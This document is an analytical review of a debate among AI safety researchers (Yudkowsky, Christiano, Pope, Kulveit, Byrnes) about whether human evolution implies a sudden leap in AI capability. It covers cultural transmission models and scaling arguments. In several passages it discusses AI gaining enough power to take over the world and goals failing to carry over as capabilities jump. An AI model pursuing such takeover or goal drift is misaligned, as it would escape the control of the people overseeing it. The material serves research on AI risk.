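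Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had not selected chimpanzees or humans for usefulness, and that AI might therefore become general by a somewhat different path. But he called Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance, because he thought Christiano had noted that the circumstances were different and then gone back to assuming smooth progress, without describing how investment in AI would turn into ability. This is a fair complaint about the prediction of smooth progress. It has less force against Christiano's other conclusion, that the evidence from evolution is weak, because showing that doesn't require a rival theory of intelligence.

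Yudkowsky also thought that the human case was still evidence about which minds are possible. As in Soares's rocket example, a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have made it capable in many domains at once, whatever evolution had been selecting for. This is a serious point, but it concerns a brain that nobody had been trying to make general, so it doesn't show that an equally large gain would remain after years of work on making AI systems useful.

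In November Yudkowsky tried to show that even a far-sighted optimiser could miss such a gain. He imagined an investor who wants fast animals and can copy ideas from other species. The investor would study falcons and ignore hominids, because people couldn't outrun a cheetah and only very recently built machines that could. General intelligence had to accumulate for a long time before it was useful for speed, and by then humans were close to dominating the planet. AI developers might likewise invest in profitable specialised systems and show little interest in a weak general one.

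Christiano replied that the comparison left out the most important use of weak general AI. The cheetah corresponds to a better robot, but he was thinking of AI that could help people design robots and, above all, better AI. Early hominids could do nothing comparable to improve natural selection. He expected AI to be mediocre at research years before it became powerful enough to take over the world, and even a mediocre research system would attract enormous investment. If he is right, developers have a strong reason to work on general ability early. But the argument now depends on a forecast about AI research that the history of chimpanzees can't confirm.

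They also disagreed about how humans became so much more capable than other animals. Christiano guessed that the main difference from chimpanzees was brain size or the number of neurons, perhaps together with more of the improvements primates had already been making. He noted that brains had been growing unusually fast among both primates and birds, so whatever started this growth came well before humans. Yudkowsky replied that if size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have reached human abilities first, since elephant brains weigh three or four times as much as human ones and large dinosaurs could have supported extra brain tissue more easily than hominids could. Christiano thought elephants needed big brains largely to run big bodies. He added that birds have small, clever brains that use little energy, which primates never evolved, so evolution clearly doesn't produce everything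 an animal could support.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the conversation, noticed that Yudkowsky's evidence pointed to better brain algorithms sometime between the dinosaurs and humans, but not specifically after the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require a major innovation after the split in the same way, although he still expected that brain algorithms had changed substantially since then. The concession matters because the hominid variation argument relies on how short the few million years since the split were. If much of the crucial improvement came earlier, the change was not as small or as quick as the argument suggests.

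By the end, most of their disagreement was about the AI industry. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required transformative AI to come from mainstream research, where many well-funded groups are already competing, and Christiano said that something like this was essential. In his experience, big jumps mostly happen where few people are working, and he expected anything close to transformative AI to receive far more investment than language models did in 2021. Yudkowsky pointed to the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear pile as odd prototypes that appeared at the edge of much larger fields. Although Christiano argued for smooth progress, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

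## The genetic bottleneck argument: Pope

Christiano attributes the human jump to what natural selection had been rewarding, while the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope attributes it to humans passing on learned knowledge that other animals lose when they die. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) shares Soares's premise that most human abilities have built up in culture, but Pope thinks this explains the human jump so completely that we can no longer infer anything about AI from it.

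The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain learns far faster than natural selection changes a species' genes.
2. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned disappeared when it died, so a species could improve only as fast as its genes did.
3. Culture let humans keep a small part of what each generation learned. Brains learn so fast that even this small part made human abilities grow many thousands of times faster than before.
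4. This explains the human jump. Individual brains didn't have to become much better in a short time.
5. AI developers don't discard a comparable amount of learning, so AI can't make a similar gain by starting to keep it.
6. The human jump is therefore no evidence that AI will make one.

This conclusion goes further than Christiano's, which was that the human case should raise the odds of jumps in intelligence by only a limited amount. Pope argues that it shouldn't raise them at all. His general rule is that once we understand why something happened, and know that the cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution in a forecast, even as an illustration. His example is a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Pope defended this reasoning against the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in the comments on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides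 No Evidence*. In a later comment, he wrote that inferring things about machine learning from biological evolution is only slightly less absurd than studying dairy products to learn about cheesy humour.

The rule is sound, but it applies only if the fourth and fifth steps are entirely true. If culture explains most of the human jump and better brains explain the rest, that part is still some evidence about what better brains can do.

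### Origins of the argument

Pope's central point predates the essay. In 2022 a reader of Soares's follow-up post objected that the genetic bottleneck is a rather odd and contingent feature of animal evolution, with no clear counterpart in how developers train language models. The reader took no position on how suddenly AI would improve, and asked whether Soares could make the same argument without the bottleneck. The reader also gave a reason to doubt that culture began with humans. Chimpanzees seem to depend on learned knowledge too, and the reader understood that those who grow up without it die in the wild.

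Pope first set out his version in a comment on a different post, *What if we don't need a hard left turn to reach AGI*, and reused much of the wording in the 2023 essay. The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation wanted arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and received 135 entries. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning entries, and sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected.

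### The calculation

Pope compares brains with natural selection by counting updates. In natural selection, one update is the change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next. In a brain, it is one small change in response to experience. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers a conservative figure, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

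Natural selection makes one update in the same period. Pope then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the culture and stays there:

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

He rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Rate of learning.** The brain makes two updates a second, day and night. If it learned only during sixteen waking hours, the answer would fall to about 84,000, which would make no difference to the argument.
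- **Value of an update.** A brain update adds at least as much useful information as a genetic one. Pope thinks it probably adds more, because the brain seems to be a better learner than natural selection, but he doesn't measure either.
- **Share that survives.** Pope chose one part in 10,000 as a low figure for the sake of argument, and doesn't derive it from any study of what people pass on.
- **Number of learners.** The calculation follows a single person. A whole generation makes far more updates, but many of them are duplicates, since almost every child learns to walk and to recognise faces.

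An error in one of these numbers would probably not matter. If only one part in a million survived, culture would still be about 1,260 times faster than genes. If each brain update were worth a thousandth of a genetic one, culture would be about 126 times faster. But the errors multiply, so if both were true, culture would be only 1.26 times faster and the explanation would fail.

The calculation is most useful for showing how a species' capabilities could jump while its brains stayed the same. The table keeps Pope's other assumptions and varies only the share of learning that survives.

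| Share of lifetime learning that survives | Rate of progress from genes and culture together (genes alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One part in a billion | about 2.3 |
| One part in a million | about 1,260 |
| One part in 10,000 | about 126,000 |

Progress speeds up in proportion to the share that survives. If that share rose slowly over a million years, so did the rate of progress. Pope's figures therefore describe how much humans stood to gain from culture, but not how abruptly the gain came.

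### Smooth brains and a sudden species

Pope argues that our ancestors' brains became more capable smoothly, as they grew larger or used better algorithms, but that this mattered little until learning could accumulate. He adds that evolution changed the human brain's structure very little while culture was transforming human life.

Pope thinks the individual brain is the right comparison for AI. Developers who enlarge a model or improve its algorithm are changing the learner, as natural selection did when it enlarged the brain. If such changes improved brains only gradually, human evolution gives no reason to think they will improve models suddenly.

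Pope gives a similar explanation for the breadth of human ability, which is central to Soares's prediction. In his view, people became competent in so many areas because each generation learned from "training data" that earlier generations had broadened and improved, partly through science. He argues that a small change to the brain could not have supplied that knowledge. He therefore sees no evidence in human history that an AI will suddenly become much more general without new data about the areas concerned.

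Much of the argument depends on these claims about brains, but Pope gives little direct evidence for them. One reader who agreed with him still wanted him to hedge, because no observation rules out a small change in brain structure as the cause of human generality.

Pope's account also includes an unstated threshold, since something allowed humans to pass on much more learning than chimpanzees do. If that was a modest improvement in the brain, then a modest improvement did have enormous consequences, much as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Pope can accept this, because he attributes the size of the consequences to all the learning that had previously been lost. A small improvement to an AI system would have a comparable effect only if there were a comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

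In reply to the objection that many other animals also pass some learning to their young, Pope has argued that these channels already carry nearly as much as they can and so add little to what a species can do.

### What it would take to repeat the jump

Pope lists three things that an AI developer would have to do to cause a jump by the same mechanism:

1. Deliberately build an inner learner whose own training objective makes no mention of what people want.
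2. Give that inner learner billions of times more optimisation power than the outer loop that produced it.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer loop.

In evolution, the inner learner is the brain. It learns from rewards, such as the taste of food, and from errors in its own predictions, and neither measures how many descendants the animal will leave. Natural selection also does not step in during an animal's life to correct it when it is learning the wrong lessons. Pope suggests that developers who worry they have built something like this by accident check for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer loop does.

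Pope considers this an insane way to build AI, even for a developer who cares only about capability. His conditions on the objective and supervision mainly affect whether the inner learner acquires the intended goals. The imbalance in optimisation power matters more for the speed of progress, but it isn't enough to produce a sudden jump. The inner learner's results also have to be lost, which Pope stresses elsewhere in the essay but omits from this list. If an inner loop did a billion times more learning than the outer loop and developers saved all of it, progress would be fast from the start and there would be no backlog to release.

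### The evidence from machine learning

To show that AI has no such backlog, Pope looks at how developers use their computing power. Like Byrnes, he compares evolution to a search over designs, and a lifetime of learning to a training run. A developer who copied evolution would train millions of tiny models with slightly different designs, note which designs worked best, delete the models and start again. Developers don't do this because it would be a poor use of their computing power. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to the results of many training runs, to relate a model's error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Pope cites these laws as evidence that the best way known to use a given amount of computing power is to train one big model.

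Developers do run smaller trials first, and what those trial models learn is in a sense lost, but the trials can use very little computing power. Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that had used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Even at a thousandth, a developer would have to run a thousand trials to use as much as the final run. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning for GPT-4 came to that much, though this is his guess, not a company figure. Even if it did, perfect reuse of the trials would only have doubled the computing power that went into GPT-4, whereas Pope puts culture's advantage over genes at more than a hundred thousandfold.

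A more obvious loss is that developers train each new model from scratch instead of building on the last one. Pope answers that every leading model uses geometrically more computing power than its predecessor, so the old models don't add up to much. Suppose each model uses *g* times as much as the one before. As a share of the newest model's computing power, all the earlier models together used:

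1/*g* + 1/*g*² + 1/*g*³ + … = 1 / (*g* − 1)

This comes to about 11% if *g* is 10 and 50% if *g* is 3. Perfect reuse of every earlier model would be useful in either case, but it would not transform the rate of progress.

Human generations don't grow in this way, because a child has no more years to learn than her grandmother had. If people had kept everything they learned for a thousand generations, each new child could have drawn on a thousand lifetimes of learning. In the comment that preceded his essay, Pope treated this difference as central. AI developers don't keep deleting half-trained models and starting again at the same size.

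This is a strong answer about training, but it applies much less to what a model learns while people are using it, which ordinary assistants mostly lose when a session ends. Anyone who thinks this loss is large could accept all of Pope's arithmetic about training and still reject his fifth step.

Pope also cites research on training methods that have two loops, as evolution does. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, for example, finds starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. In the inner loop, a copy of the model takes a few steps of gradient descent on a handful of examples from one task. The outer loop uses the adapted copy's performance on fresh examples of the same task to adjust the shared starting weights, so that later copies will do better. The software discards the adapted copy and keeps only the starting weights, much as a species without culture passes on only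 its genes.

According to Pope, this method used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner loop than in the outer loop. A later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, achieved about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop's computation removed, and even with no inner loop at all. The starting weights apparently supplied most of what the tasks required. Pope infers that a large imbalance between the loops is inefficient, and he doesn't think even a hundredfold difference is plausible in practice.

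The experiments support him only up to a point. Researchers typically tested these methods on small problems, such as sorting images into categories after seeing a few examples, and there isn't much to learn in such a short inner loop. An animal has to learn things its genes can't encode, such as where food will be this year or which of its neighbours is dangerous. Inner learning could quite possibly be essential for the animal even if it is dispensable in the small problems.

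AI training has also changed since Pope wrote. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. One reader has suggested that very long chains of reasoning on hard problems come close to meeting Pope's three conditions, because the model does a great deal of thinking between weight updates. Another reader replied that developers can update the weights using the content of the reasoning as well as the final result, whereas natural selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also starts each problem with everything it learned in earlier training, unlike a newly hatched octopus. These differences are real, but the reply assumes that training stores the useful parts of the reasoning.

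A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* largely accepted Pope's explanation of the human jump but thought that AI might still get a "boost from culture". The internet contains far more knowledge than any early human could draw on. A model with a shallow understanding of this knowledge might suddenly get much more out of it after learning to tell good sources from bad ones and to build reliably on its own insights.

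To illustrate this, the commenter imagined making digital copies of themselves and giving the copies a thousand subjective years to read the internet. Copies made at age twelve would probably produce little of value, but copies made at nineteen might have some chance of producing something extremely useful. If the same is true of AI, the overhang would consist of knowledge that nobody had lost, so Pope's evidence about wasted computing power would not rule it out. However, the example relies on an intuition about people, and models might equally well get a little more from the same text with each improvement.

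### Two routes to fast progress

Pope thinks that two kinds of feedback could produce a fast takeoff in AI, and that neither closely resembles what happened to humans. When a critic seemed to read the essay as predicting slow progress, Pope replied that its whole point was to consider rapid gains from sources other than gradient descent.

In one, AI systems contribute to AI research, and Pope expects progress to speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Humans had no such feedback loop because they have never been able to redesign their own brains.

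In the other, AI systems seek out the training data that would make them more capable. For example, a system could improve at bioengineering by repeatedly gathering and analysing new biological data, much faster than human scientists do. This is closer to culture, because the system learns at each stage from what it produced at the previous one.

Pope still expects both to produce smaller jumps than culture produced in humans. When culture took over from genes, knowledge began to accumulate through a process several orders of magnitude faster than any before it. AI research and data collection would speed up a field that already makes rapid progress and keeps most of its results. Pope also expects data refinement to have limits, because a system would have trouble extending its abilities to a new area without real observations from that area, just as scientific theory can go only so far without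 experiments.

Pope also expects these gains to be easier to manage. AI research and systems that explore for themselves already exist, so people can study the dangers before either becomes very powerful. Soares predicts that an AI's goals will fail to carry over when its abilities leap ahead. In response, Pope lists eight techniques for making models behave as intended and eleven recent advances in capability, and he doesn't expect a catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. He urges researchers to start testing these 88 predictions. His main exception is for techniques that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He is more worried about AI that refines its own data, because models get their values mostly from data and many rounds of refinement could change those values in unexpected ways.

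A jump in AI capability could be much smaller than the human one and still be enormous. If AI systems made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year, even though the acceleration would be less than a ten-thousandth of the one Pope calculates for culture.

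## The objection that culture was a new kind of search: Kulveit

Pope's explanation of the human jump depends on a vast amount of learning that animals kept losing and humans found a way to keep. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this was what changed. In a 2023 reply, published after Pope's essay won its prize, Kulveit placed Pope's version of evolutionary history somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". Kulveit thinks nobody understands well enough how culture transformed humans to rule out something similar in AI.

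### What animals already pass on

Pope wrote that changes in the genes are the only way for one generation of animals to pass information to the next. Kulveit lists many others. Parents teach their young, and the young imitate them. A mother's hormones affect her offspring before birth, and she may pass on useful microbes. Chemical marks on DNA can change how the young use their genes. Beavers leave dams behind. (Kulveit had first posted a list like this as a comment on Pope's essay, and had GPT-4 write it.)

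Natural selection has repeatedly produced ways for parents to pass on some of what they have learned, so doing this must be useful and not too hard to evolve. Kulveit therefore finds it surprising that a huge gain from passing on more went unused. If passing on more were enough to produce a civilisation, every species that learns a lot from its parents should have built one.

However, most of the channels on the list carry very little learning. A young beaver that inherits a dam doesn't inherit her parents' experience of building it. Hormones might prepare her for a harsh winter, but they can't pass on a technique. Only teaching and imitation pass on skills in the way Pope's argument requires, so the objection depends mainly on how much animals can learn by watching.

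Kulveit's evidence for this is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. He cites a figure of about 10% for their share of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. He thinks these cells let monkeys copy their parents' movements by sight, and that this channel can carry as much as a brain can learn. If monkeys have such a channel and still accumulate so little, a narrow channel can't be holding them back.

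Neuroscience gives this premise only weak support. Researchers discovered mirror neurons in macaques, which seldom learn a new action in experiments just by watching it. Many of the cells respond to the goal of an action, such as grasping food, rather than the exact movement. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much the cells contribute to imitation and whether they evolved for it or develop as an animal learns to connect what it sees with what it does. Counting the cells also doesn't measure how much of a skill one individual learns from another.

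Animals' observed behaviour is better evidence. Claidière and Sperber (2009), in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, reviewed experiments in which one animal learns from another and then becomes the model for a third. Using a formal model as well, they concluded that imitation may spread a behaviour through a group but isn't faithful enough to keep it stable over generations. However, accurate transmission may not depend on close imitation. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that a learner who combines watching with trial and error may copy a skill more reliably when conditions vary. On this evidence, animals probably do lose a good deal of what they learn when they pass it on, as Pope's argument requires.

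Kulveit has a more modest alternative that doesn't rely on mirror neurons. Animals may have passed on about as much learning as was worth the effort, until some other change made it worth passing on more. In that case, the human talent for teaching and learning would be a result of the jump, not its cause. Kulveit warns that evidence from modern humans can't settle the matter, because their genes have had perhaps ten thousand generations to adapt to life with culture. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but this doesn't show that their wild ancestors had an unused capacity for harmlessness.

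### Culture as a second evolution

Kulveit suggests that the decisive event was the start of a second kind of evolution, in which ideas rather than genes compete and spread. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. Kulveit applies it to ideas, which spread if the number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, much like the chain reaction in Yudkowsky and Soares's uranium pile. Ideas also vary, and people keep some and drop others, so selection can improve them. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) similarly treats human culture as an evolutionary system that may never run out of new forms.

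This search runs in many brains at once, continues after they die and works much faster than natural selection. Kulveit credits it with finding fire, symbolic language, and specialisation and trade. Cooking, for example, let people spend less energy on digestion. A mother who teaches her children to keep a fire going passes on only a little information, but the children also gain energy from cooked food, and that energy is not something they learned. The amount of learning that culture saved people is therefore a poor measure of what they gained from it.

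Derex (2021) argues in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* that human cumulative culture depends on people gradually exploiting more natural phenomena, and that not just any accumulation of culture would have produced it. This supports Kulveit's claim that the gains came from what people found in the world. But Derex describes a gradual process, and a search that makes one large discovery after another need not begin with a jump.

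If Kulveit is right, showing that AI training wastes little learning isn't enough to rule out a jump. AI systems that built on one another's discoveries might find large advantages that no system had learned before. Kulveit thinks that if the cultural explanation is evidence about AI at all, it is evidence for a discontinuity, but he admits that nobody knows how to apply it to AI. Like Pope, he doubts strong conclusions drawn from human evolution, including the conclusion that AI will improve suddenly.

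### The 128-bit spell

Kulveit illustrates the danger with a toy example in which animals can already pass on plenty of information. In a fantasy world, any early human who exactly repeats a certain sequence of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The sequence takes up only as much computer memory as 16 letters of plain English text, so it would be easy to remember and teach. But it would be hard to find, because there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, sequences of that length.

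People could go millions of years without the spell, however good their memories were, until somebody discovered it by luck and taught it to her children. If every child of a spell-caster learned it perfectly, a 50% advantage would spread the spell from one person to almost everyone in a population of 500,000 in about 65 generations. The jump would come from that particular piece of information, not from people passing on more information.

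This is a fair objection to Pope's calculation, which measures how much learning survives, not how valuable that learning is. But the jump in the example is sudden because 127 correct bits are assumed to be worthless. In communication, partial progress is usually useful. Vervet monkeys benefit from separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and each further call could be useful too. Rules for combining words might be closer to all-or-nothing, but the example can't show that they were.

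In a later exchange with Pope, Kulveit compared language to a modem. Telephone wires could carry far more information than a voice call uses, so connecting a modem at each end produced a jump without any change to the wires. He noted that people have taught sign language to apes, and guessed that sign language would help wild apes too. Captive apes have learned many signs, but researchers dispute whether they used grammar, and nobody has shown that a wild group would keep using the signs.

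AI might also have a code waiting for it. Distillation often relies on examples that the teacher model writes in human language. Kulveit mentioned the idea that a format better suited to neural networks could make this much more efficient. (He also pointed out that a chatbot forgets what a user has explained once a new session starts.)

### Pope's reply and Cannell's threshold

Pope replied that the channels on Kulveit's list are roughly saturated. They increase how much an animal knows, but not how fast knowledge grows across generations. A young chimpanzee who learns to crack nuts from her mother starts ahead of one who has to work it out alone, but her daughter will start with only the same advantage. In humans, the amount passed on keeps increasing, so fast learning within each lifetime can add to that growth.

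Homing pigeons show how animal traditions can improve and then stop improving. When inexperienced birds fly with experienced ones, the route can get shorter over successive generations, but never shorter than a straight line. According to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, researchers have often accepted this improvement as a simple form of cumulative culture.

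Kulveit answered that "saturated" is the wrong word. He thinks monkeys could pass on more by imitation than they do, but that it isn't worth it for them. If he is right, they would need only something worth passing on, not a better way of passing it on, for more to be transmitted.

Pope also conceded that a stock of unused resources was necessary but not sufficient for the human jump, which also required things like paying attention to other members of the species and not living entirely under water. Kulveit then asked what counted as a resource. He thought that if the energy in firewood did, Pope's account had become easier to defend but less informative about AI.

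Jacob Cannell, who joined the discussion, thought Kulveit had missed the main point. Cannell argued that civilisation became possible only when people passed on enough new knowledge to outweigh the knowledge lost when each person died. He thought that without symbolic language, none of the channels on Kulveit's list could carry much general knowledge of the world.

Kulveit doubted that this was literally true, but said that it would prove his own point if it were. Symbolic language is more like a piece of code than a larger quantity of data, and a species might acquire a code suddenly. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* treats language as one of several improvements in how accurately people pass on knowledge, along with sharing attention, understanding what another person is thinking, simplifying the steps of a task and deliberate teaching. If these came one after another, any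 of them could have taken humans past Cannell's threshold, and the one that did need not have been the largest.

### A simple model of the threshold

The following model is only an illustration, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Let *K* be the amount of useful knowledge in a population:

knowledge in the next generation = *fK* + *rK* + *g*

Here *f* is the share of existing knowledge that the young copy successfully, *r* is the share they add by building on what they inherited, and *g* is the amount they invent afresh. If *f* + *r* is less than 1, knowledge levels off where gains and losses balance:

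*K* = *g* / (1 − *f* − *r*)

If *f* + *r* is 1 or more, knowledge never levels off. The table sets *g* at 10.

| Share copied (*f*) | Final level if nobody builds on inherited knowledge (*r* = 0) | Final level if each generation adds 8% (*r* = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.91 | about 111 | 1,000 |
| 0.919 | about 123 | 10,000 |
| 0.92 | 125 | no limit |
| 0.95 | 200 | no limit |

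When nobody builds on inherited knowledge, improving copying by raising *f* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the level of knowledge, and then growth stops, as Pope says happens with animal channels. When each generation adds 8%, the same improvement crosses a threshold at 0.92, and knowledge eventually grows by about 3% per generation.

Pope's argument also seems to work without the word "saturated". In the model, knowledge levels off at 500 because the population then forgets as much as it adds, even though nothing in the equation limits how much a brain can hold or a teacher can pass on. So even if Kulveit is right that monkeys have spare capacity, their traditions could still stop growing.

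A very slow change in copying can make knowledge grow abruptly. Suppose *f* starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.00001 per generation, while *r* stays at 0.08. After 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years, *f* reaches 0.92 and knowledge has grown from 500 to about 4,000. After another 1,000 generations, *f* is only 0.93, but knowledge has passed a million.

Pope can correctly point out that no brain in this story suddenly improved, and Kulveit that a tiny change in one number separated stagnation from explosive growth, just as a virus causes an epidemic when its reproduction number rises from slightly below one to slightly above. They differ over what to look for in AI. The model supports Pope on one point, because developers can copy an AI's weights exactly and so can't gain much by making the copies more accurate. It supports Kulveit on another, because a rise in *r* can also take a population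 past the threshold. If people copy no better than before, with *f* fixed at 0.95, knowledge levels off at 1,000 when *r* is 0.04 but grows without limit when *r* is 0.06.

Real populations don't have fixed values of *f* and *r*. Knowledge usually gets harder to learn as it becomes more complex. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* argues that inaccurate transmission forces each learner to reinvent large parts of a skill, and that the time and effort this takes limit what a culture can sustain. A population might therefore cross one threshold, grow for a while, and then stall until it found a better way to teach.

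### What the published models found

In *One cultural parent makes no culture* (2010), Enquist, Strimling and colleagues worked out when a single learned skill can survive. Suppose each young animal tries to learn from one randomly chosen adult, its "cultural parent", and succeeds with probability *p* if the adult has the skill. The share of animals with the skill is then multiplied by *p* each generation. If *p* is 0.9 and everyone starts with the skill, only about 35% have it ten generations later.

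With *n* cultural parents, a learner has several chances. If *x* is the share of adults with the skill, then:

share in the next generation = 1 − (1 − *px*)ⁿ

The skill can persist only if *p* × *n* is greater than 1, so with two cultural parents *p* must exceed 0.5. If *p* is 0.6, the share of people with the skill settles at about 56%, and if *p* is 0.7, at about 82%. In small populations chance eventually wipes out any skill, but Enquist and colleagues found that a small increase in *p* could turn short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones.

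They also tested whether a useful skill could survive with only one cultural parent. If *p* is 0.9, the skill would have to increase survival time by 111% to remain in 90% of the population, which is far more than is realistic. Copying is rarely even that accurate. Birdsong is one of the most accurate traditions in animals, yet it has an error rate of 15–25% per generation, even though young birds learn from several tutors.

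These results suggest that a species could pass a threshold by becoming more sociable, without copying any single adult more accurately. The model follows one unchanging skill, so it shows how traditions last but not how they improve. Enquist and colleagues infer that longer-lasting skills give people more opportunities to refine them, and that a small gain in accuracy could therefore have made a large difference to human culture.

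Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, modelled the improvement itself. In their model, a population can invent traits, modify them, combine two into a third or lose them in transmission. The accuracy of transmission (*f* in the illustration) had the most influence on whether culture accumulated. Combining and modifying traits (*r*) mattered less, and novel invention (*g*) seemed unimportant. This favours Pope's emphasis on keeping what people learn over Kulveit's picture of a single lucky discovery, although a lucky discovery that improved transmission would fit both.

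The anthropologist Joseph Henrich showed in 2004 that population size can create a threshold too. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but their results vary, and in a large group somebody is more likely to do better than the model. If *α* measures the typical shortfall, *β* the spread of results and *N* the number of learners, then:

change in average skill per generation = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

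If *α* is seven times *β*, average skill falls in a group of 400 and rises in a group of 1,000, with the dividing line at about 616. The model assumes that learners can identify the most skilled person and have access to them, which becomes less realistic as the group grows. Still, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which culture also accumulated more readily in larger or partly connected groups. In Henrich's model, skill can begin a long rise when more people are in contact with one another, even if nobody's brain has changed.

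*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates brains and culture evolving together. It assumes that bigger brains can hold more knowledge but raise the risk of death, and that knowledge lowers this risk and helps animals have offspring. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals that have small brains and no knowledge. Each animal learns either alone or from its parent, and may later learn from better-informed adults. Some animals move to another group, and then each survives or dies. An animal with brain size *b* and no knowledge has a *b*²/10,000 risk of death, which is 1% for a brain of size 10 and 25% for one of size 50.

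They ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years. They counted culture as cumulative if an average individual would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge alone. When the animals began as social learners, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 0.85. It required nearly perfect accuracy when the animals began by learning alone, which Muthukrishna and colleagues consider more realistic.

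The starting point matters so much because, when nobody knows much, an animal that copies its neighbours does worse than one that experiments. Natural selection therefore removes copying before there is anything worth copying. The simulation makes this problem somewhat worse by giving individual learners an early advantage, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken literally. Cumulative culture also required an environment in which knowledge was useful, ancestors who were good at learning alone but not too good, and a society in which a few knowledgeable individuals didn't have most of the offspring.

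This largely answers Kulveit's puzzle about why animals left such a large gain unused. Better copying might eventually have brought large benefits, but natural selection couldn't favour it if the first steps made animals worse off. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) reaches a compatible conclusion from another model. Crude copying evolves when learning alone is burdensome and infrequent, and it works well when skills are simple and problems are easy. Accurate copying needs stricter conditions, which could explain why so many animals learn from one another but so few accumulate culture.

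The simulation gives less support to Pope's claim that individual brains improved smoothly and culture then built on them. Once knowledge starts to accumulate in the simulation, natural selection favours bigger brains that can hold more, and those brains let still more knowledge accumulate. If human evolution worked like this, the improvement in brains was partly a result of the jump that Pope wants to separate from it.

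### Applying the models to AI

One forum writer used the simulation to answer Christiano's argument that the human jump looks abrupt because evolution hadn't been selecting for the relevant abilities. Natural selection in the simulation favors useful knowledge from the first generation, yet a take-off can still occur. So an ability can apparently jump even when it has been selected for all along. This is a difficulty for Christiano's general rule, though AI developers, unlike the simulated animals, can sometimes foresee how useful an ability such as copying will become.

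The writer then suggested that AI might follow the same sequence as humans. In this account, our ancestors became fairly good at learning alone, and then social learning suddenly made that ability much more valuable because each individual could use what others had worked out. AI research might likewise be stuck on individual learning, and progress could be rapid once systems learn well enough to benefit from one another. The writer presented this as one plausible account of human success among several.

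A reader objected that social learning was valuable to humans largely because big brains need so many resources. In the simulation, the resources a brain needs grow with the square of its size. One brain of size 100 needs as much as 10,000 brains of size 1, so it makes sense to spread the work of discovery among many small brains that learn from each other. The reader thought the resources an AI system needs grow only in proportion to its size, so developers might as well put all the learning in one large model. Knowledge stored in a model also isn't lost through death, so it doesn't have to be passed on. The writer replied that social learning would still be useful to developers who were short of hardware, and the reader moved only slightly towards expecting jumps in AI.

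The reader's assumption about cost is too simple. Running a model twice as large costs about twice as much, but training it costs about four times as much if developers follow the scaling laws that Pope cites, because they also use about twice as much text. This gives developers some reason to divide learning among several systems. But they can merge the results into one model's training data, which early humans could not do with their brains.

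## The view that the analogy is poor but a jump is still possible: Byrnes

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution works too differently from AI training to be much of a guide to it, but he still expects a large and fairly sudden gain in AI capability. People can keep figuring out new things for themselves with no obvious limit. Byrnes thinks the language models of early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, and that some later kind of AI will.

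### Programmers in place of evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argued against the forecast that programmers will create AGI by writing an automated search. In this forecast, the search does most of the design work, and the AGI it finds no longer depends on it. Evolution produced the brain in roughly this way. Byrnes instead expected programmers to design the learning algorithm themselves, which is why he compared the genome to source code and a lifetime of learning to a training run.

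Engineers who borrow from nature have usually worked this way. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but didn't use anything like natural selection to find their design.

Byrnes explains why learning algorithms are suited to design by humans by comparing two kinds of program. An image classifier is too complicated for anyone to write by hand, but it runs in a fraction of a second, so a search can test huge numbers of versions. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles but may take weeks to run. At a thousand tests a second, a million tests of a classifier take about 17 minutes, while a million two-week training runs, one after another, would take about 38,000 years.

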